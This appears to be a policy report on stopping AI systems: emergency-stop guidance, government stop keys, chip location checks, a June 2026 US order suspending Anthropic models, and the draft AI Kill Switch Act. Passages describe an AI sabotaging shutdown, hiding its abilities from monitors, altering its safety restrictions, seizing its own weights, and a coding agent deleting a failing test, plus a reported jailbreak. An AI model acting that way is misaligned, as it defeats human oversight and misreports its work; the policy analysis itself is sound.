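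The NCSC also advises telling an agent when it should stop and seek human approval. An agent may lose these instructions during long tasks when its software compresses earlier text, so operators may need to repeat them. DIGIT, a technology news site, quotes the NCSC's warning not to rely on prompting alone. A prompt can make ordinary stops tidier, but the emergency stop has to work even if the agent ignores its instructions.

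Gulf News points out that stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, so staff may have to correct customer records and check for unfinished transactions and scheduled work before restarting it. An operator should therefore keep a log of the agent's actions where the agent can't change it.

Operators also have to decide what happens while staff investigate an alert. OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The activity therefore stops even if nobody answers, but an agent could do a lot of damage in half an hour. An operator could suspend the agent's riskiest permissions during those 30 minutes and let the rest of its work continue.

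### A mandatory stop and critical services

In July 2024, a mandatory stop at very short notice threatened services whose operators had done nothing wrong. DigiCert issues digital certificates, which let browsers and other software check that they have reached the right website. When the issuer revokes a certificate, software may refuse to connect to the site. DigiCert discovered that it had left out an underscore in one of its methods for checking who controlled a domain. Industry rules gave it 24 hours to revoke the 83,267 affected certificates, which belonged to 6,807 customers.

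Alegeus, which processes payments for health benefits, obtained a temporary order from a federal court in Utah that barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert also gave customers in exceptional circumstances, such as operators of critical infrastructure, until 3 August to replace theirs.

The affected customers averaged about 12 certificates each. If replacing one by hand takes 20 minutes, one employee could replace 12 in four hours. A customer with 1,000 certificates would need 14 people working around the clock to finish within the day. Customers whose software replaces certificates automatically could meet the deadline much more easily.

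A strict deadline limits how long a faulty certificate might help someone impersonate a website. If the issuer could grant exceptions, its best customers would press for them, and customers would have less reason to prepare. But the missing underscore was very unlikely to have helped an impostor, while a sudden revocation could have interrupted health payments. A better rule would keep the 24-hour limit for certificates that someone may be misusing and allow several days for purely technical faults. An independent body would have to decide which limit applies, because the issuer and its customers both have reasons to call a fault technical.

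AI providers could make the same distinction. A provider that retires a model for commercial reasons can give months of notice. One that finds a serious flaw may be able to disable only the affected capability while customers move their work elsewhere. If the model is actively attacking other systems, waiting for customers to prepare would let the attacks continue.

### What to record before deployment

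The NCSC's earlier guidance, from May 2026, says organisations should settle before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. They should also record the safe state for each situation, the fallback system, the notice period and the people to inform. For the invented hospital whose AI system assigns beds, the record might look like this:

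| Situation | Safe state | Fallback | Notice | Whom to inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | Finish current assignments, then stop | Staff assign beds by hand | Two weeks | Wards and the ambulance service |
| Errors on one ward | Stop assigning beds there and keep running elsewhere | That ward's staff | None | The ward and the duty manager |
| Provider retires the model | Keep running until staff have tested a replacement | A model from another provider | Six months, by contract | Wards and the software supplier |
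| Provider cuts off the model without warning | Keep the latest bed list available to read | Reserved capacity with another provider, then staff | None | All wards and the ambulance service |
| Suspected intruder | Cut the system's access to patient records | A recent bed list stored offline | None | The security team, then all wards, by phone |

The hospital should test each fallback on a busy day, since staff who can assign beds by hand on a quiet Sunday may not be able to during an epidemic. The contacts should also be reachable in an emergency. During one emergency, Waymo's hotline could not be reached for almost an hour.

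An attacker can choose the moment when a stop will do the most harm. Suppose a one-hour stop does one unit of harm in 99% of hours, but 100 units in the remaining 1%, when a major accident has filled the hospital. A stop at a random time does about two units of harm on average, while an attacker who waits for news of an accident can do 100. An estimate based on past faults would be 50 times too low for this attack. During a major accident, the hospital can postpone maintenance and require a second approval for any stop that isn't urgent. Before the system fails, it should also call in staff who can assign beds by hand, as Waymo reduced its fleet before the storm.

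## Deciding whether a government should hold a stop key

With a stop key, government officials could halt an AI system without asking the company that runs it. A hospital's AI supplier can guard its own means of stopping the system, but it can't guard a copy that a government holds. Computer scientists have argued since the 1990s about a similar power called exceptional access, a built-in way for a government to get into or act on an otherwise secured system. Most of that argument was about encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it.

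### The case against exceptional access

In 2015, the heads of the FBI and the British government were calling for guaranteed access to encrypted messages and phones. In response, fifteen security experts argued in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) against building that access into everyone's products, because it would add complexity, create a target and raise the question of which governments would get a key. They did not object to police reading a suspect's data with a lawful order.

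Complexity matters because each new feature can interact with others and open a security hole. Police also use their access in secret, which makes it harder to test, and a manufacturer would have to recognise genuine requests from thousands of agencies. This argument is weaker for a key that stops AI models, because only a few companies run the most capable models, the command has a single function, and drills can be public. The argument is stronger for a key built into chips because, as Abelson and colleagues point out, fixing security faults in hardware already in use is expensive and often infeasible.

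The keys would also be a concentrated target, because anyone who stole them would have the same access as the police. Engineers normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but the police wanted data too quickly for either method. A key that could stop every large AI company would be at least as tempting to steal. It would be easier to split, though, because a government might need it once in several years rather than every day, and gathering three approvals might add only minutes.

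The hardest decision is which governments should have a key. Abelson and colleagues ask whether a British developer whose app has users in China must give access to the Chinese police, and whether two governments would both have to agree to a request. An AI model may have users in dozens of countries. If ten governments each hold a key that works alone, and each has a 1% chance per year of misusing or losing it, the annual chance of at least one wrongful stop is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If two rival governments must both agree, either can block a stop that the other urgently needs.

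The paper compares exceptional access to a requirement that every plane be controllable from the ground. Such a requirement would help with a hijacking or a suicidal pilot, but its costs and risks are so large that nobody takes the idea seriously. The comparison fits a stop key even better than wiretapping, because a stop key, like remote control of a plane, lets an outsider take control of a working machine.

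### Clipper, Greece and Salt Typhoon

The Clipper chip was an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Each communication carried a field that investigators could use to recover the key. In 1994, Matt Blaze showed that the checksum protecting this field was only 16 bits long. About one in 65,536 made-up fields would pass, so a user could keep trying until one did, then use the encryption without giving investigators a way to recover the key. The government gave up its wider push for access to keys in 2000, under pressure from industry and some allies.

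The flaw in the Clipper chip let users evade the government's access but did not let intruders in. A similar flaw in a stop key would let an AI system keep running when the government tried to stop it. A developer who wanted to evade the key might build a system that passed every inspection but ignored the real command, while honest companies would still risk being stopped wrongly.

The Greek case is closer to a forged stop. Vodafone Greece had bought a telephone switch from Ericsson without paying for wiretapping features, but an upgrade in 2003 added them anyway. The company did not have the auditing tools that normally came with them. In 2004 and 2005, someone secretly switched the features on and tapped the phones of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. The tapping went on for ten months, until some text messages failed to arrive, and nobody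 has identified the culprits. An AI company could likewise receive a stop function in a supplier's chips or software and not know it was there to protect.

In November 2024, the FBI and CISA said that hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into several US telecoms companies and copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. Press reports said the group, known as Salt Typhoon, had reached the carriers' wiretap systems. This is weaker evidence than the Greek case that built-in access causes intrusions, because the agencies did not say that the hackers got in through those systems. But it shows what an intruder can gain from them. A government's stop console could similarly reveal which AI models officials suspected of being dangerous.

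Somebody had to discover these cases and make them public, so we can't use them to estimate how often built-in access fails. Abelson and colleagues mention a test that is better evidence of how hard such access is to build safely. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, examined telephone switches designed to meet wiretapping mandates and found security problems in every one submitted.

### A key or a duty

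A government can have the power to order a stop without holding a key, by requiring the company to stop the system when told. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill described in Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), would create such a duty without giving the government a key.

The difference matters most when someone breaks into the government's systems. If the government holds a key, the intruder can use it to stop the AI system directly. If the company instead has a duty to stop the system when ordered, the intruder has to forge an order and persuade the company's staff to obey it, and the staff can telephone the ministry to check. The company can also object to an order it considers unlawful before stopping the system. But the staff may refuse, take too long or be unreachable.

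A key therefore helps only when the company fails to stop the system and the government's command would still work. If an AI model has locked the staff out of the servers, it may have locked the government out too.

Suppose an emergency occurs once every ten years, and the company fails to obey in one of every 20. A key that always worked would prevent one missed stop every 200 years on average. If the key also had a 1% chance per year of causing a wrongful stop, it would cause one about every 100 years. The key would then be worth having only if a missed stop were more than twice as harmful as a wrongful one, which is easy to believe for a model that might copy itself to other machines.

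But the government could place the same duty on the data centre's operator, who can cut the power or the network. If the operator also fails one time in 20, independently of the company, both fail in one emergency in 400. The key would then prevent only one missed stop in 4,000 years, so a missed stop would have to be more than 40 times as harmful. The government should therefore impose this second duty before taking a key itself, although the two duties would not be very independent if one firm both develops the model and runs the data centre.

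### How a stop differs from a wiretap

A stop key is in some respects less dangerous than the wiretapping cases suggest. The Greek taps ran for ten months before anyone noticed, but the users of a stopped AI service would notice within minutes. An operator can often restart a stopped system, whereas nobody can make an eavesdropper forget a conversation. Replacing a stolen stop key also ends the danger, while a stolen decryption key may still expose years of old messages after it is replaced.

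But the owner has to know about the theft first. An intruder could copy the key and leave it unused for two years, so that the first sign of trouble was the stop itself. The intruder could time the stop for a war or a major accident, and the damage might be done by the time the owner learned of the theft. A single stop command could also hit every customer of every AI company at once, whereas an eavesdropper has to choose whom to listen to.

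Any government key should therefore reach only one company's systems at a time, and only pause them. A pause that ends after a few hours unless a court extends it would limit the damage from a stolen key. It would also limit how much pressure a government could put on a company by using its own key, a possibility foreign customers can't ignore.

### Nvidia and the suspicion of a kill switch

The dispute over AI chips shows how much that possibility worries buyers. Nvidia made the H20 chip for China to comply with US export rules. In July 2025, soon after the United States lifted restrictions on its sale, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor that could serve as a remote kill switch.

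Nvidia denied that its chips had a kill switch and opposed proposals to add one. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia objects to controls that can disable chips "without user knowledge and consent". It says its chips are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, among other places. Nvidia also cited the Clipper chip as a warning. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, Nvidia prefers software features that the user controls.

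Nvidia has a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers, and its list covers far more than anyone needs to regulate. A law could apply only to the most powerful data-centre chips and leave medical scanners alone. But some hospitals and traffic systems will also depend on AI services running in those data centres, so the narrower law would reduce the problem without removing it.

### The Chip Security Act

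The main US proposal, the Chip Security Act, would locate chips without disabling them. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. That year Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

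A House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already includes the Chip Security Act. Lawmakers were still circulating revised wording for the final defence bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

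The industry's public and private positions may differ. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) takes his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account, and he says the company never put anything in writing.

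Nvidia itself has since made some tracking compulsory. On 30 November 2026, it said that some overseas cloud companies must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where those chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

### How a location check could become a stop

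An early draft of the Act, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would accept on-site audits, a US company's certification or an electronic check. For the electronic check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times its reply, which includes proof of the chip's identity. The signal and reply cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would take at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away.

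The check is hard to cheat because a smuggler can delay a chip's reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer. For a chip in Shenzhen to pass, the smuggler would have to extract the secret that proves the chip's identity and use it in a device near the server.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the features the bill would require could make chips less secure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that such checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. Both could be right, since a check that reveals only a rough location may still run on faulty software.

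The bigger risk would come from letting a failed check disable the chips. An attacker who slowed a data centre's network could make its chips appear to be abroad, and so shut down the data centre without stealing any key. If a failed check led only to a phone call and an inspection, the same attack would waste a day of an inspector's time.

### Licences that expire

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip, but that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027. That bill would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

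If these licences also expired without renewal, a thief with the signing key could keep smuggled chips running, which would be a missed stop. Someone who wanted to cause a wrongful stop wouldn't need the key, because blocking the renewals would be enough.

Longer licences make a failure of the renewal service less harmful, but they also delay a deliberate stop. Suppose licences last 30 days and each chip renews when ten days remain. The service could then fail for more than a week without stopping any chip. But a chip whose licence the government refused to renew would keep running for another 10 to 30 days. That delay is acceptable for smuggled chips, which may work for years, but it makes the stop key useless against an AI model that is attacking other computers. A one-hour licence would stop the model sooner, but a service failure of just over an hour could stop every chip that depended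 on the service.

Supporters of hardware controls propose dividing the key among several parties to reduce the risk from a single theft. A command to disable a chip might need signatures from the manufacturer, the US government and the country where the chip is supposed to be. If that country were Malaysia, Washington could not cut off Malaysian data centres without its consent. Malaysia would have little reason to withhold its signature for chips that had been smuggled to China. But the same veto could be disastrous if a dangerous model were running in a Malaysian data centre and the government hesitated. Dividing the key also would not stop an intruder from using a flaw in the chip to skip the signature check, as attackers could skip the login on MegaRAC's server controllers.

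Their other answer is to narrow the function. It could disable only a chip's ability to work with thousands of others, which large training runs need, while still letting the chip handle small tasks. A data centre serving hospitals might then keep some services running, although large models also need several chips working together to answer requests.

Legislators can require location checks on chips now and have inspectors investigate chips that fail. When Barnett and colleagues reviewed such controls in 2025, there was no working prototype of a disabling function. Legislators should not require a disabling function until outside experts have attacked working examples, because a flaw discovered after the chips are sold may remain for as long as they run.

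## Constraining government orders to stop an AI model

A government can order a company to halt a model even without a stop key, and a genuine order can still be mistaken, too broad or a means of pressure. The clearest example is from June 2026, when the United States first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone within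 hours. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, according to The Free Press Journal. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer required a licence, which ended the restrictions after 18 days (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

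The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic says researchers at a Commerce Department centre tested both the new safeguards and the earlier ones, and found them "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's account, and it had an interest in reporting the findings favourably.

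### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The order followed a report of a jailbreak in Fable 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

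Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, so the company relied on a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In its statement, Anthropic does not mention a request to withdraw the model.

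The two sides may have been describing different things, since finding a flaw in software is only one step towards a working weapon. Anthropic's account is easier to test, because an independent expert could give GPT-5.5 the same codebase and compare its results with Fable 5's. This would show whether Fable 5 added anything dangerous.

### The legal basis

The government had not published the order's legal basis when Rozenshtein, a law professor, analysed the order three days later. He thought it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technical information as well as goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had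 already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Whether the rules allow a ban on all foreign access depends on what the government was trying to control:

- The model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, fit export law best. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem.
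- Dangerous answers, such as help with cyberattacks, arguably count as controlled information. Banning all foreign use to prevent them makes sense only if Anthropic's filters don't work well enough, which is the point in dispute.
- Remote use of the model is the hardest to bring under the rules, because they have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them that far.

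Rozenshtein concludes that the legal authority is plausible but criticises the letter for applying no standard to contested facts. He wants Congress to set a standard and define a process.

### Was the order coercive?

There is some evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, it had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic was still challenging a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, which is hard to explain if those capabilities were the concern.

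On the other side, a credible partner had reported a problem, and the government had its own reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. It lifted the order once Anthropic added safeguards. That outcome is consistent both with a security problem that Anthropic fixed and with government pressure that worked.

Even on Sacks's account, the government used the order to make Anthropic do something it had refused to do. Like any regulator enforcing a rule, the government should have had a good reason, in this case a security one. Without a published standard or the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it did, which is a serious fault in the order even if the officials acted in good faith.

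### How a ban on foreigners became a global stop

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. It led to one because Anthropic had no narrower control that would have satisfied the order.

A better way to identify foreign users might not have been enough to comply with an order to suspend "all access," which allows no errors. If a model had 40 million foreign users and a nationality check caught 99% of them, the other 400,000 would still have access. An order that restricts a group's access should therefore specify how accurate the check has to be.

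Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and a foreign accountant using Fable 5 for spreadsheets posed no threat. The government apparently chose nationality because the law it could use, export law, applies to foreigners. An order to block the reported technique for everyone would have fitted the problem better. The dispute ended in much the same way, with stronger safeguards and a rule that sends blocked requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

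Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would have let American customers keep their access in June. But they would require collecting identity documents from a huge number of people, and a government could then cut off one country's citizens with little political backlash. An order that also shuts out American businesses brings immediate complaints, which give the government a reason to end it.

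Controls that cut off particular functions or customer organisations have fewer drawbacks. A company should list in advance which functions and customers it can cut off separately, and how reliably. Officials should have to consult that list before deciding how far an order extends.

### Who and what the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. They cited the June order when they announced the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The clauses described here come from a 13 July draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Summaries of the introduced bill in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* match the draft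 on thresholds, main triggers and penalties.

The draft applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

The revenue test could exclude the newest models. If each model counts as a separate technology, a model that goes on sale in January 2027 has no revenue from 2026, so the duties could not apply to it until 2028. Fable 5 would have been exempt in June 2026 for the same reason. The Department of Homeland Security must revise the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so it could close this gap, but it would be better for Congress to fix the text itself.

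Covered companies must be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. These accounts include any that the secretary of homeland security identifies as likely to violate the law or even just the company's terms of service. The clause requires only that companies be able to suspend such accounts, and an emergency order to suspend them still requires a "covered incident".

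There are four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

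The last category is very broad because it has no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program arguably pursues an unintended goal. The department could then order action against the model, limited only by the requirement of proportionality.

The definition may also be too narrow because it excludes events during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face began in an internal OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the incident that helped prompt it. A lawyer could reply that the draft defines red-teaming, one kind of test, as taking place "in a controlled environment", which agents attacking another company have left. But the Act should settle the point explicitly and cover powerful models before their release.

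### Orders, appeals and penalties

The secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of CISA, decides whether a covered incident has happened. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. All of them work for the same president, so this consultation offers little protection against a politically motivated order.

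The department could order a model stopped only after an incident had occurred. No one would need to have died, because concealment or an unintended goal is enough. But the department could not stop a model simply because experts had shown that it could help build a weapon. The announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), refers more broadly to systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm.

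Any action the secretary orders must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. In an article published by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu describes the principle more strictly, as restricting a model first and shutting it down "only when nothing less will do". The draft has no such rule for emergency orders. It requires the department to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model or moving services to an earlier version, and disruption to critical infrastructure only when it writes its general rules. The department should have to consider both before each order, because that is when it will know which hospitals and power companies depend on the model.

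A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. If this procedure had applied in June, Anthropic would have had until Sunday evening to object, and the government could have refused by not answering by the following Friday.

The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The draft sets no deadline for the court's decision and gives customers no right to challenge an order. A hospital that lost its model would therefore depend on the company to object, and the company might prefer to stay on good terms with the government.

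Fines reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so defying an order could cost almost 15 times what the system brings in. As with copyright takedowns, refusing is far riskier than obeying, even when the order is probably wrong.

The draft is much more lenient towards a stop that doesn't work. A technical defect isn't a violation if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose stop failed in a real emergency might therefore pay nothing if it met that deadline. The exception makes sense for paperwork, but a stop that fails when needed should count as a violation unless the company had tested it regularly.

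### What the draft leaves out

The draft has no rule for authenticating orders. Someone forging an order would threaten a company with enormous fines and press its staff to act quickly, much like criminals who send fake emergency requests from police email accounts. The department could sign its orders digitally and name officials whom companies can call to confirm them.

The bill also doesn't require companies to protect the shutdown mechanism. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, argues that the mandate would endanger critical infrastructure. The comparison with the Clipper chip is loose because, as Anadolu explains, the bill gives the government no direct access to a company's servers. But every covered company would have to maintain a command that can shut down a major model, and intruders would want to use it. The department's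 voluntary standards for shutdowns are due 180 days after enactment, three months after its binding rules are due, so companies might build their shutdown mechanisms before they see any guidance.

The draft also sets no expiry date for an emergency order and no conditions a company must meet to get permission to restart. It requires the company to preserve the weights, which makes a restart possible, and requires the department to verify that the model has stopped. A model could stay off for months after the company had fixed the problem. The order should state what the company must fix and who will check the fix, and give the department a deadline for deciding whether to allow a restart.

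### Rival proposals

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Lieu will be part of the House Democratic leadership.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch on any advanced model sold in the United States but let the companies decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September and that Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy's approach would give officials no new power to abuse, but it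 relies on a company to switch off its own product, perhaps at great cost, when the danger is mainly to other people.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could act before an incident, but predictions are harder to check than events, so they are easier to misuse. The bill would also license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and these organisations could provide an outside check on stop orders. In November, Trahan circulated an outline of changes to the bill's treatment of state laws, but no revised text had been released by 26 November.

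So far California has only studied the idea of a kill switch. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that set up an expert panel and told it to consider one, The Indian Express reports. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required one. Hale (2026) reported on 14 September, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that the UK government had rejected calls for a kill switch.

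| Proposal | Who decides on a stop | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | In committee, November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Blocked from fast-track passage, September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Introduced, changes under discussion in November 2026 |
| California executive order | Undecided | Panel created, September 2026 |
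| UK proposals | – | Rejected by the government, September 2026 |

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger kill switches, what the switches would shut off and when a shutdown would be justified.

### Which safeguards would have changed the June case

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have prevented the June order, because the draft would not change the Commerce Department's export powers, and Commerce could have sent the same letter. The Department of Homeland Security might have had no power to act under the Act, since a demonstrated jailbreak that had harmed nobody would not clearly be a covered incident. Limits on stop orders need to apply whichever department issues them.

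Four safeguards might have helped, depending on which account of the jailbreak is right.

| Safeguard | If Anthropic is right | If Sacks is right |
|---|---|---|
| A stated standard | The government has no grounds for an order | Anthropic knows what it has to fix |
| Disclosed evidence | Anthropic can rebut it immediately | Anthropic can block the technique sooner |
| An outside check | The order ends within days | The order stands, with better public support |
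| Automatic expiry | Officials must justify each extension | Officials extend the order until the flaw is fixed |

The standard for ordering a model stopped has to require more than the existence of a jailbreak. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that halted any model with a jailbreak would halt nearly every new model. A better rule would apply only when the jailbreak lets people do serious harm that they could not do with models already on the market.

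Disclosing the evidence would probably have helped most, because it is useful whichever account is correct. The government could have given it to Anthropic in confidence, without publishing instructions for the jailbreak. The outside check should come from experts who don't work for the department that issued the order, unlike the Commerce researchers who tested the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute could have started quickly because it had already helped test Fable 5 before its release. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that third-party assessment found too dangerous.

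Expiry is the weakest of the four constraints if officials can renew an order just by signing a form. If the June order had expired every three days, the government would have had to renew it five times to keep it in force until 30 June. This would have restrained the government only if each renewal required new evidence or a court's approval.

### When an emergency leaves no time

The main objection to these safeguards is that an AI model could do irreversible damage while officials gather evidence and experts debate it. This is a good argument against requiring a hearing before every stop, but a much weaker one against requiring a hearing afterwards.

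Suppose an outside check of a stop order takes two days. Waiting for the check lets a dangerous model run for two more days, while stopping first takes a safe model offline for that time. If half of all orders are justified, stopping first does less harm on average when a day with the dangerous model running is worse than a day without the safe one. That may not be true when hospitals rely on the model and its alleged flaw is disputed, so officials should start with a narrower restriction in that case.

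A stated standard would not delay an emergency order, because legislators write it in advance. The other safeguards can come after the model is stopped. The government could order an immediate halt, give the company its evidence within 24 hours and obtain an outside opinion by the third day, when the order would lapse unless a court extended it. Even this schedule would have been faster than necessary in June if Sacks is right that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw, since they evidently had time to wait for an answer.

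A justified order could still lapse because the court is slow or nobody files for an extension, as the mandate of Compound's guardian did. If someone requests an extension on time, the law could keep the order in force while the court decides, for perhaps a week at most so that delay doesn't become another way of extending it.

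## Limiting a supplier's power to disable what it sold

A supplier can often cut off a customer without a government order, because many products still depend on their maker after the sale. Software with online activation regularly contacts the maker's server and stops working if the server doesn't confirm the licence. The buyer can lose access if the maker refuses to confirm the licence, or if the maker has gone bankrupt and nobody runs the server. A machine with a remote lock runs until the maker sends a command to stop it. Other machines have software that restricts repairs. For example, it may compare a new part's serial number with a stored list and block the machine from running until an approved technician enters a code.

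Suppliers use kill switches against theft, unpaid bills and unsafe repairs, but the switches also give them leverage in a dispute. Suppose a factory contests a $50,000 bill and would lose $200,000 for each day its machines were off. If the supplier can switch them off, the factory will probably pay even if it is sure of winning in court.

### Cars that won't start after a missed payment

Starter-interrupt devices, the kind the Texas Auto Center intruder misused, let a lender keep a borrower's car from starting. The New York Times reported in 2014 that about two million American vehicles had one. Lenders said the devices let them lend to people they would otherwise turn down.

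One borrower told the newspaper that she couldn't drive her feverish daughter to hospital because the lender had disabled her car when she was three days behind on her payments. Others said their cars had shut down while idling or on the road. The manufacturers replied that the devices can only prevent a car from starting. In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued a loan servicer, USASF Servicing, accusing it of wrongly disabling cars thousands of times, including when borrowers were not in default.

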